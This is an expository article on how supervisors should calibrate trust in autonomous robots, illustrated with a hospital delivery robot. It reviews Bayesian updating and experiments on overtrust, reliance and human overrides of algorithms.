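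Gershman argues that this can be entirely rational, and his main example comes from astronomy. The orbit of Uranus did not fit Newton's theory of gravitation. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and calculated that an unseen planet must be disturbing the orbit, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan. He died convinced that Vulcan existed, but it did not, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the orbit. Like these planets, the supervisor's bed may or may not exist, and she won't know until somebody looks down the corridor.

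Her reasoning becomes circular if she uses her trust to interpret the surprise and then counts that interpretation as new support for her trust. She believes the bed is there only because the robot turned west. If she then counts the turn as another time the robot knew better, her trust will rise after every surprise, whatever is in the corridor. Until someone checks, she should carry forward the lower figure, 0.91 instead of 0.99. It would also be circular to decide, after seeing the turn, that her map must be poor because the robot could not be wrong. She may use the 40% figure if she has a separate reason for it, such as a notice about building works. Kim, Park and Young (2020) similarly distinguish between cases where keeping a belief is compatible with rational reasoning from a strong prior and cases where it isn't.

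A run of surprises should lower even very high trust. Suppose the 5% and 60% figures apply to robots with sound and faulty navigation respectively. Trust of 0.99 should then fall to 0.89 after one surprise, 0.41 after two and 0.05 after three. This calculation assumes the surprises are independent, so three detours around the same bed count as one. A supervisor whose trust is still 0.99 after three unrelated detours that nobody has checked trusts the robot more than those figures justify.

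Two supervisors who disagree about a robot may both be reasoning well. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that people with opposing beliefs can sometimes both become more confident after seeing the same data. A supervisor who thinks the robot's obstacle sensor works may see the detour as further evidence that it does, while a colleague who thinks the sensor is faulty may see another false alarm. Checking the camera in the east corridor would help them more than arguing.

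People seem to revise their trust in a source when it makes an unexpected claim, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate someone's reliability from 0 to 10, before and after hearing that person make a claim. Expected claims raised the rating by about 0.45 points, and unexpected ones, such as that Valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, lowered it by 1.12. When they repeated the experiment with 79 people, expected claims had a similar effect, but unexpected claims lowered the rating by only 0.2 points, which was not clearly different from zero. The claims came from imaginary people, so the results may not carry over to robots.

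A 1997 chess match may show the opposite response, in which a surprise raises someone's opinion of a machine. Near the end of the first game between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and IBM's computer Deep Blue, the computer made a move that looked like a terrible blunder. According to Boyd's *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, Kasparov spent the evening on the move and decided it showed how deeply the machine was calculating. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explains in Foo's radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014) that the program had a bug and had played a random move. Campbell's theory is that Kasparov came to overestimate the machine, which would explain why he resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn.

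Kasparov's aide, Mig Greengard, told Foo that Kasparov denies that the buggy move affected his play. But Greengard's explanation of the resignation is fairly similar. Deep Blue had played a very strong move earlier in the second game, and Kasparov then assumed that it would not have allowed a draw. As an opponent, Kasparov had good reason to suspect traps, and he could have looked for the draw on the board. According to Greengard, he was sure that the computer had already searched for one, so he did not look himself.

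### Trust as a set of possible robots

Bayes' rule needs a set of hypotheses. Zahedi and colleagues built their framework around one such set, the models that the supervisor thinks the robot might be using. The framework also includes the robot's actual task model, Mᴿ, and the supervisor's own model, M*, which represents what she considers the best way to do the task, regardless of what she thinks the robot can do.

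From M* she forms a contract, C, which is a standard that she expects the robot's behaviour to meet. Her trust rises with the probability she gives to the robot meeting it. That probability is appropriate when

Σ P(C | M) × P(M) = P(the robot meets C | Mᴿ).

The left side is her expectation, averaged over the models she considers possible. The right side has to mean the actual chance of success for a robot that acts on Mᴿ, not the robot's own estimate, which could be far too high if its map is bad.

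When the robot does something unexpected, the supervisor updates the probabilities she assigns to the models, and her trust changes as a result. An explanation from the robot could also change these probabilities. The supervisor in the earlier example was 70% sure that the robot had an up-to-date map, and her trust was about 0.82. The robot then turns west, which it would do on 5% of trips if its map were up to date and on 20% if its map were old. The probability that the map is old rises from 30% to 63%, and her trust falls to about 0.67.

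A colleague might also start at 0.82, because he is certain that the robot succeeds 82% of the time with any route. The turn would not change his trust, since he has only one model. If 82% is the robot's actual chance of success on ordinary trips, both have appropriate trust before the junction, but only she can learn from the turn. The equation measures whether trust is at the right level, not whether it will respond properly to new evidence.

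Zahedi and colleagues tested the framework with 123 people recruited online. Participants imagined that they had to advise their company on buying a robot. They read about a task and the kinds of robot they might see, answered 15 questions about trust, watched a video of the robot at work and answered similar questions again. Each person saw one of six videos:

| What the video was about | Good news about the robot | Bad news about the robot |
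|---|---|---|
| Performance | It lifts a heavy block | It fails to lift the block |
| Process | It puts the easiest purple block in a bowl | It moves red blocks aside to reach a harder purple block, then puts that one in the bowl |
| Purpose | It helps the participant's friend win a contest | It helps the friend's rival |

Trust rose significantly after all three good videos and fell sharply when the robot failed to lift the block. Trust also went up when the robot took the inefficient route to the purple block, although Zahedi and colleagues had predicted a fall. Most of that increase was in answers about performance. Answers about process, such as whether it was easy to follow why the robot worked that way, hardly changed.

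The ratings probably rose because participants were unsure at first whether the robot could do the job at all, and then saw that it could. In the framework's terms, their contract seems to have been that the block should end up in the bowl, and the route mattered little. The rise is statistically significant (p = 0.02 in a one-tailed test), but only 21 people saw that video. The reported degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated the ratings before and after as if they came from different people, which usually makes a real change harder to detect.

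The result applies to people who have seen both the odd behaviour and the successful ending, and the hospital supervisor at the junction hasn't yet seen the ending. Her trust may well recover when the medicines arrive, and even end up higher than before, but she can't use the result to decide what to think while the robot is still in the west corridor.

### Capability and intention

In the contest video, the robot helped the wrong person, yet the fall in total trust was small and not significant. With 18 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a real fall. The questionnaire may also be partly responsible, since many of its questions are about whether the robot completes its task, and this robot successfully stacked the blocks for the rival.

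Trust in a robot's capability is the expectation that it can do what it is trying to do, and trust in its intention is the expectation that it is trying to do what the supervisor wants. Xie, Bodala and colleagues separated the two in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), using an online game with 400 people. Participants decided whether to let a drone choose between two locations or give up three points to take control and choose for themselves. The drone had either high or low capability and preferred either risk or safety. In rain, for example, a capable drone succeeded 83% of the time and a less capable one never did. Xie and colleagues told half the participants that another player was controlling the drone, and analysed the main questions using the 200 who believed it was a robot.

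After watching a drone search for targets in five scenarios, participants rated the more capable drones higher for capability and the risk-taking ones higher for risk. They then considered two new tasks without seeing any results. Capability ratings changed less when the new task needed the same skill, and risk ratings changed less when it involved the same kind of risk. Participants apparently judged capability and risk separately and carried both judgements over to the new tasks.

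Overall trust was more than twice as strongly associated with capability as with intention. But intention was very important when people decided whether to let the drone choose. If participants thought the drone liked risk, those who preferred the risky option were more willing to hand over control, and those who preferred safety were less willing. Leaving intention out of the statistical model worsened its fit about twice as much as leaving out capability, and a model with only overall trust also did much worse. The study compared two attitudes to risk, which is a mild difference in intention, so it does not show how people would respond to a robot with an entirely different goal.

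Participants had the most difficulty recognising the cautious, low-capability drone. Only 52.5% identified it correctly, and 22.5% thought it was cautious and highly capable. Xie and colleagues suggest that it tended to choose the safer location and so succeeded more often. A delivery robot that keeps to the usual corridor could build a good record in the same way.

A good record also does little to rule out a different goal at the junction. If the dispatcher has sent the robot to the wrong ward, a more capable robot is more likely to get there. To tell a different goal from a mistake, the supervisor can ask whether the unexpected action serves some purpose. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) makes a similar distinction for political sources. In the model, people who lack expertise make claims at random, while biased people make claims that suit their side, so an implausible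 claim is stronger evidence of bias when it suits the speaker's side. A detour that passes the charging point when the battery is low suggests that the robot is going to charge, so the supervisor can expect it to stop there. If it drives past, a mistake or a real blockage becomes more likely.

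## Experiments on whether people go along with robots

Bayes' rule describes how a supervisor should respond to a surprise, but people don't necessarily respond that way. In a staged fire, volunteers followed a robot that had got lost a few minutes earlier. In online versions of a similar task, many people gave up on a robot after one bad run. Across the experiments, some participants had to follow a robot, some received its advice, and some had to decide whether to check on it. None of them was in quite the same position as the hospital supervisor, who watches a robot act and can stop it.

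### A robot guide in a staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, showed volunteers how a robot behaved in an ordinary task, then let them choose whether to follow it in an apparent fire. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a news release from the researchers' university, Georgia Tech, describes the set-up. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. It led each volunteer to a conference room, but for half of them it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

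While the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving through the door they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

That count leaves out two people who never left the room and two more whom the researchers excluded, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016). If the two who stayed count as not following, the rate is 26 out of 28, or 93%, which is still very high given that half of them had just watched the robot get lost.

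The researchers also tested worse robots. One stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the volunteers that it had broken down. Another pointed towards a dark room during the fire, with furniture blocking the way. Most people who saw this did not leave by the door they had entered, and Gizmodo reported that two of them squeezed past the furniture.

Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed, so of the 16 in the follow-up conditions, 11 followed, two waited and three left. A later paper by the same group, *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), counts one more person as having followed or waited. On either count, the dark-room result comes from only a few people, and some of those who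 didn't leave may have been waiting for the robot to do something else.

The volunteers who had seen the robot get lost had a reason to doubt its navigation. But they did not know where the fire was, and going back meant walking through the smoke-filled hallway. Gizmodo pointed out that they might have thought the robot was sending them away from a fire near the entrance. Trying an unfamiliar exit could have been reasonable in that situation, even if the robot was a mediocre guide. The people whom the robot directed to the dark room could see that there was no obvious way out, so their behaviour is better evidence of overtrust, although there were far fewer of them.

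### Why the volunteers followed

Afterwards, most participants said they had followed the robot because it knew more than they did, or because nobody would have programmed it to lead people astray. This is very close to the belief Zahedi and Sreedharan attribute to a trusting supervisor. However, people often explain their behaviour in hindsight in ways that make it look sensible. When the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81% indicated that following it meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues think these participants worked out their answer from what they had done.

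Some participants also said they followed the robot because of the sign on its side, which suggests that they were responding to its apparent role. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment. Others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but had not felt in immediate danger. If they assumed that the experimenters would keep them safe, they would have seen no risk in following the robot, and their behaviour shows little about what they would do in a real fire.

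Many participants had not noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. They relied on the robot but did not defer to it, since they had no contrary judgement to set aside. Wagner and colleagues accept that these people may not have realised they had a choice, and so their decision may not have involved trust. They also cite earlier research suggesting that people become passive in emergencies and accept most instructions.

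A later, larger experiment found a similar rate of following. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning their 112 participants, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. The 2016 result is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke, at least for following a robot guide. The explanations above would fit the new result just as well, so it does not show why people followed.

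### The same choice on a computer screen

People were much less forgiving in simulations. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) asked online participants to find their way out of two simulated mazes and offered them a robot guide in each. About half of the people who were guided badly in the first maze said afterwards that they trusted the robot less.

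After a bad first run, participants' decision to use the robot again depended on the stakes. In one version, they could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for getting out quickly. In another, they had to imagine an emergency in which they would survive only if they found the exit in time. Use of the robot fell by 50% in the emergency version but by only 30% in the bonus version. Some people in the bonus version no longer trusted the robot but kept using it because they thought it was better than having no guide. An observer who saw only their choices would have concluded that they still trusted it.

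In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) added a crowd to a simulated evacuation. A simulated robot first led online participants to a meeting room by an inefficient route that included a figure of eight around some office cubicles. When an emergency began, animated people ran towards one exit while the robot pointed to another, equally far away. When the robot gave no message, 78% of participants followed the crowd and 12% followed the robot. The researchers then tested four messages, each on about 60 people.

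| Robot's message | Participants who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

These figures help separate explanations that are hard to tell apart in the staged fire. If people had gone along mainly out of politeness, the bare request should have produced most of the increase. The rate rose from 12% to 22% with the request, which could have been chance. It was 44% when the robot claimed to know the closest exit, a statistically significant increase over 22%. Calling itself an emergency robot may have given the robot some authority, but the 32% rate was not significantly different from either 22% or 44%. The comparisons with the silent robot are weaker, because those participants came from an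 earlier experiment.

The people who followed the robot that claimed to know the exit probably did so partly because they thought it knew something they didn't. But their only evidence for this was the robot's own message, and they had just watched it go round in circles. In a second experiment, Nayyar and colleagues compared a short claim to know the closest exit with a much longer explanation of how the robot knew. The longer explanation didn't lead more people to follow the robot (39%, against 42% for the short claim), and it made the evacuation about seven seconds slower.

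Time pressure alone cannot explain why everyone followed the robot in the staged fire, since the online participants also had a countdown on their screens. The staged fire had smoke, a robot in the same hallway and no crowd to follow instead. Any of these could have made the difference, but the two kinds of experiment differ in too many ways to tell which one did.

### Advice from a robot that was guessing

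In the evacuations, people often had no firm opinion about the right exit. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants commit to an answer before the robot gave its own. They ran two studies with a simulated armed drone, the first with 135 people in a laboratory and the second with 423 people online.

On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot then gave its opinion, disagreeing with their answer half the time, at random. Participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

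| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

UC Merced's news release *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) summarises this as a fall in accuracy from about 70% to about 50%, but that fall applies only to the trials on which the robot disagreed. Since people almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, their accuracy over all trials would have been about 63% in the first study and 53% in the second.

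The 41.3% is also hard to reconcile with the other results. If the robot had contradicted right and wrong answers equally often, and people had changed 67.3% of each, they would still have been right about 45% of the time. But Holbrook and colleagues report that people were less likely to change a right answer than a wrong one, which should have put their accuracy above 45%. The loss in the second study may therefore have been somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

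Participants had little chance of discovering that the robot was guessing. It told them that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them after a trial whether they or the robot had been right. The disagreements were also weak evidence that the robot was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have drawn that conclusion from them. The robot disagreed with participants on six of the 12 trials. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical participant in the first study on about four, if its mistakes were independent of the participant's.

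There is fairly good evidence that participants changed their answers because they thought the robot was better at the task. In the second study, they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85. The more capable they thought it was compared with themselves, the more often they changed their answers. If their ratings had been correct, this would often have been sensible. Their mistake was believing the robot was good at the task when they had never seen it get an answer right. However, participants rated the robot's intelligence only after the task, so some may have rated it highly because they had followed its advice.

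Politeness seems to have mattered much less. The second study included a robot that looked like a machine, gave its opinions in a text box and did not react to participants' decisions. Participants still changed their answers 65.1% of the time when it disagreed, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid. In the first study, having the humanoid in the room rather than on a screen made no detectable difference. Participants may have assumed that the experimenters would not give them a useless robot, and this explanation is harder to rule out.

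Uncertainty also played a part. In the first study, people who changed their answers had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Many who switched were therefore giving up something close to a guess. A supervisor who has just seen an empty corridor on camera has much better evidence, so she could go along with the robot much less often.

### Checking on a robot less often

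People can also go along with a robot by not checking what it does. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari during which a robot at home would feed their cat. Each day they chose between a jungle outing, with pictures and interesting facts, and a dull car journey to a village where they could check on the feeding and call for help if the robot had failed. The robot worked well until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. The cat died if the participant checked on none of those days.

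| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

By the end, 58.2% of the cats had died. Before the trip, participants had watched the robot prepare food well or badly and had read good or bad customer reviews. The demonstrations and reviews affected people's initial trust in the robot, but had no significant effect on the number of checks or deaths. Participants apparently gave more weight to a few weeks of their own good experience than to other customers' bad experience.

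Checking every other day, or three or four times a week, would have guaranteed that the cat was saved. Participants averaged only 3.2 checks in the first week, when they had hardly any experience of the robot, so some of the risk they took did not come from trust built up over time.

The later decline fits the idea that good experience makes people watch less, but it has other possible explanations. Every participant had the same robot, so the study had no comparison group in which time passed without good experience. People may have checked less because they were tired of the car journey. Ullrich and colleagues also suggest wishful thinking, where people persuade themselves that the cat is safe because they want to go on the outing. They inferred trust from behaviour and did not interview participants about their reasons. The cat was imaginary, although participants said on average that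 they had behaved much as they would in reality.

For all this, people only had to expect the robot to do tomorrow what it had done today, without thinking that it knew more than they did. A supervisor who stops looking at the floor plan after a month of good deliveries may be thinking the same way, and she could still be ready to stop the robot if she happened to see it turn west.

### When an unexpected action lowers trust

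Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, studied a case closer to the turn at the junction. Their 82 participants went on a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot, which was leading them to a helicopter supply drop. They first saw the planned route on a map and in a video, then practised it with the robot, crossing a river by a bridge. On the actual mission, the robot turned off the route before the river came into view. It said nothing to half the participants and told the others that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up.

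Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7. The rating fell after the silent turn but stayed steady when the robot explained itself, and just after the turn the two groups' ratings differed by 1.2 points. So these participants did not assume that the robot had information that justified the turn unless it told them what that information was.

The participants could not check the explanation, and it was wrong for half of them, who learned at the end that the riverbed contained quicksand and that they had missed the helicopter. Until then, the explanation had protected trust in the robot equally well in both groups. In a real operation, such an explanation would help a supervisor who worried needlessly about a good detour, but it would also reassure one whose worry was justified.

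The mission's result mattered at least as much as the explanation. At the end, participants who had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those who had failed. Even the silent robot regained trust when its route worked. Similarly, the robot that took an inefficient route to the purple block gained trust once people had seen it succeed.

The silent turn may have been especially alarming because the researchers had told participants that it was crucial to keep strictly to the plan the team had agreed with the helicopter pilot. The robot was therefore disobeying an instruction as well as behaving unexpectedly. A hospital robot that is free to choose its own corridor might lose less trust. The explaining robot also gave regular spoken updates, so its voice may have contributed to the difference, although the updates alone had no effect on trust during the practice run.

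People can also be too quick to abandon a machine. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still does better than they would. The students in Mangalindan and colleagues' grocery-shelf study came close to this, since they often lost points by interrupting the robot when their trust was low. The maze experiments are not a clear example, because the robot always performed as badly in the second maze as in the first, so people who stopped using it were right to do so.

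These findings conflict with the evacuation results less than they seem to, because Kox and colleagues measured what people thought of the robot, while the staged-fire experiment mainly measured what people did. In the bonus version of the maze, which measured both, many people's trust in the robot fell further than their use of it. Quite possibly, the volunteers in the staged fire also thought less of the robot after it got lost, and followed it anyway because they had no better idea.

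### Following a robot and failing to stop one

Wagner and colleagues stress that a person following a robot out of a building, unlike an operator, has no control over the robot. The volunteers in the staged fire also had to act to go along with the robot, by walking towards an exit they didn't know, and anyone who could not decide would have stayed where they were. The hospital supervisor, by contrast, goes along with the detour by doing nothing. If she is undecided, or reaches for the button too slowly, the robot continues west. Supervisors may therefore let robots continue even more often than evacuees follow them, without trusting the robots more than evacuees do.

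On the other hand, some of the pressures on the evacuees would be weaker for her. There is no smoke, the robot has not asked her to do anything, and she has authority over it. She is also watching the robot as a dot on a floor plan. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people were more willing to throw books in the rubbish at a robot's suggestion when it was in the room than when it was on a screen. Later studies have not consistently found this effect, and the drone study did not find it.

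People may need little trust in a robot to let it carry on. In a 2017 study summarised by Wagner and colleagues, Booth and colleagues sent a robot to the locked doors of a dormitory to ask passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time, and individuals about 80% of the time when it looked like a food delivery robot. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. They are unlikely to have thought it was safe because it knew more than they did. They may have found it awkward to refuse a direct request, or not taken their own suspicion very seriously.

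Participants in Kox and colleagues' study could neither stop the robot nor leave it, so their lower ratings do not show whether they would have intervened. Kox and colleagues propose giving people more freedom to respond in future experiments, for example by making them supervisors who can change the plan. They also want to test robots that can hold a conversation, which language models have made much easier to build. Their robot had only a few recorded messages, so participants could not ask it how it knew that the river was dry.

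## When accepting the robot's decision is the better choice

In the experiments, people sometimes followed a robot they had reason to doubt and sometimes interrupted one they should have left alone. Whether a supervisor should accept an unexpected action depends on how likely the robot is to be right, given that it has surprised her, and on how much she would lose by wrongly accepting the action or wrongly interrupting it.

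Let q be the chance that the robot is right, given the surprise. Let S be the payoff if she lets a good plan continue, F the payoff if she lets a bad plan continue, and T the payoff if she stops the robot, which is the same for good and bad plans. On average she does better to let the robot continue if

q × S + (1 − q) × F > T,

which is the same as

q > (T − F) / (S − F).

The right-hand side is her acceptance threshold. With the payoffs from Zahedi and Sreedharan's planning study (100 points for success, −200 for failure and 50 for stopping), the threshold is 250/300, or 5/6. Stopping a good plan scores 50 points less than letting it run, while letting a bad plan run scores 250 points less than stopping it. The robot therefore has to be right at least five times for every time it is wrong to justify accepting its decisions.

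A supervisor should compare 5/6 with the chance that the robot's plan is right given what she has seen it do. Her trust of 0.95 is the chance that a plan is right before she knows what the plan is. In the earlier invented example, right plans surprised her 5% of the time and wrong plans 60% of the time, so the chance fell to 0.61 once she saw the robot turn west. Letting every such detour continue would lose about 16 points on average, while stopping would gain 50. She should therefore stop the robot, even though her trust was calibrated and the robot is more likely right than wrong.

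The same figures determine how much she must trust the robot before the surprise to accept its decision. Wrong plans surprise her 12 times as often as right ones, and letting a bad plan run does five times as much harm as stopping a good one. She therefore needs odds of at least 12 × 5, or 60 to 1, that the plan is right, which is a trust of about 0.984. If her floor plan were out of date, so that right plans surprised her 40% of the time, odds of 7.5 to 1 would be enough. Trust of 0.95 is equivalent to 19 to 1, so she should then let the same turn continue.

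### How the stakes change the threshold

The 5/6 figure applies to one set of payoffs. The table compares it with three invented hospital cases, using the 5% and 60% surprise figures throughout.

| Case | Success | Failure | Stopping | Chance needed after the surprise | Trust needed before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning study | 100 | −200 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.984 |
| The robot may fall down the steps | 100 | −2,000 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
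| The robot can restart within seconds | 100 | −200 | 95 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| A patient urgently needs the drug | 100 | −200 | −150 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

Irreversible harm raises the threshold because a fall that destroys the robot or injures someone on the steps is much worse than a late delivery. A threshold this high is also hard to meet with evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in 500 is wrong, the hospital would need about 1,500 trips without a failure. A supervisor with a record of 100 deliveries can't know that her trust should be 0.998, even if every one succeeded.

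A stop is often easier to undo than a failure, so the threshold for accepting the robot's decision is also high when the robot can restart within seconds. But stopping can be riskier than letting the robot continue. If a patient needs the drug within ten minutes and no porter is free, stopping the robot almost guarantees a bad result, so the supervisor should accept a detour even if it will probably fail.

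### Pausing to ask

She may also be able to pause the robot and find out whether the east corridor is blocked. Suppose pausing takes 10 points off the payoff and a porter can tell her for certain. She then lets the robot continue if it is right and stops it if it is wrong. With the planning study's payoffs and a 0.61 chance that the robot is right, pausing yields about 71 points on average, compared with 50 for stopping it and −16 for letting it continue.

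Pausing the robot is better than either stopping it or letting it continue when the chance that it is right is between 0.20 and 0.96. A supervisor whose trust falls from 0.99 to 0.89 after the surprise is still above the 5/6 threshold, so she should let the robot continue if her only alternative is to stop it. If she can also pause it and loses only 10 points by doing so, she should pause. The information she gains from pausing is worth most at the threshold, about 42 points, because she has the least reason there to prefer either continuing or stopping.

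A less reliable answer is worth less. If the porter is right nine times in ten, his answer is worth about 18 points to the supervisor at 0.61, instead of 31. An answer that would be the same either way is worth nothing. A robot with an old map will report a blockage whether or not the bed is still there, so she learns little by asking it what its map shows.

### Accepting too much and accepting the wrong things

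A supervisor who judges many detours can accept too many or too few. She can also accept a sensible number but choose the wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separated the losses from these two kinds of error in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when people accept a machine's correct recommendations and reject its incorrect ones. Guo and colleagues object that this definition doesn't separate a person's beliefs about how often the machine is right from their ability to tell when it is right. It also counts every mistake equally, even if the person had almost no reason to prefer one option. They instead define reliance level as the probability that a person follows the machine when the two disagree, which in this setting is how often the supervisor defers to the robot.

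They then compare four payoffs. R is the most that an ideal decision-maker could earn by choosing case by case with the available information. R₀ is the payoff from the better of two fixed rules, always following the machine or always following the person. B is what the person actually earned, and Rᵐ is the most an ideal decision-maker could have earned while accepting the machine's recommendation as often as that person did. The two losses are

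reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀).

Suppose a supervisor sees a robot make 100 detours, of which 61 are right, and a camera would show which ones. With the planning study's payoffs, an ideal supervisor, who stopped only the wrong detours, would earn an average of 80.5 points per detour, compared with 50 for stopping every detour.

| | Lets continue | Right plans among them | Points per detour | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
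|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 61 | 45 | 32.5 | 0 | 1.57 |
| Colleague | 50 | 50 | 75 | 0.18 | 0 |

The supervisor accepts the right number of detours but too many of the wrong ones, so her results are worse than if she had stopped them all. Her colleague accepts too few, but this makes little difference to the results. A hospital that looked only at how often each of them let the robot continue would retrain the colleague instead of the supervisor.

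Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations did not improve performance because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

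The size of that loss depends on how much an ideal decision-maker could have known. In their main calculation, Guo and colleagues treat the experimental results as the full truth about each case, which credits the ideal decision-maker with some success that was due to luck. They acknowledge that this overestimates what is achievable, and report that a more conservative calculation led to the same conclusions.

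In another of the reanalysed experiments, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could gain only slightly by sometimes siding with the participant. If a delivery robot were that much better than its supervisor at choosing corridors, she would do best to accept its choices and watch for other problems.

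### Whether people's overrides help

A supervisor has to estimate how likely the robot is to be right, and she may do this badly. Most of the evidence on whether people get better results by overruling machines comes from studies of computer advice.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard summary of the evidence, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23). When the AI was better alone, adding a person reduced performance (g = −0.54), but when the person was better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46).

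Two tasks in one of the experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a supervisor may not always be an effective safeguard, since she would be least able to correct the robot where it most outperforms her.

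The pattern has continued with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments had tested AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small human checks of their work. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this may reflect other features of those experiments.

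Unlike these averages, a study of bail decisions isolates overrides, and its results are worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The working-paper version adds that the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so some judges evidently could tell when it was wrong.

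Angelova and colleagues needed special methods because a court cannot see what a detained defendant would have done if released. A hospital supervisor has the same problem. If she stops the robot at the junction and sends a porter, nobody learns whether the detour would have worked. Unless someone checks the corridor afterwards, her log will include every bad detour she allowed but none of the good ones she stopped.

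In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain why letting judges overrule an algorithm could improve or worsen decisions. Judges may know something useful that the algorithm doesn't, such as a defendant's remorse, but tiredness or a defendant's manner can also influence them. A judge may also overrule a prediction for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as deterrence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges often overrule algorithms, and that there is little evidence about when this improves decisions.

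In college advising, by contrast, *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reports suggestive evidence that students did better because advisers used their own judgement alongside an algorithm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of such a programme at Georgia State University, where advisers plausibly based about two-thirds of their interventions on things the algorithm did not take into account. But it also cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Even frequent intervention will not help much if people intervene on the wrong recommendations.

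Two recent robot studies come closer to the hospital case. In the first, *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. They tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress. To judge their corrections, the researchers trained a separate expert program on each task. By its estimates, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before.

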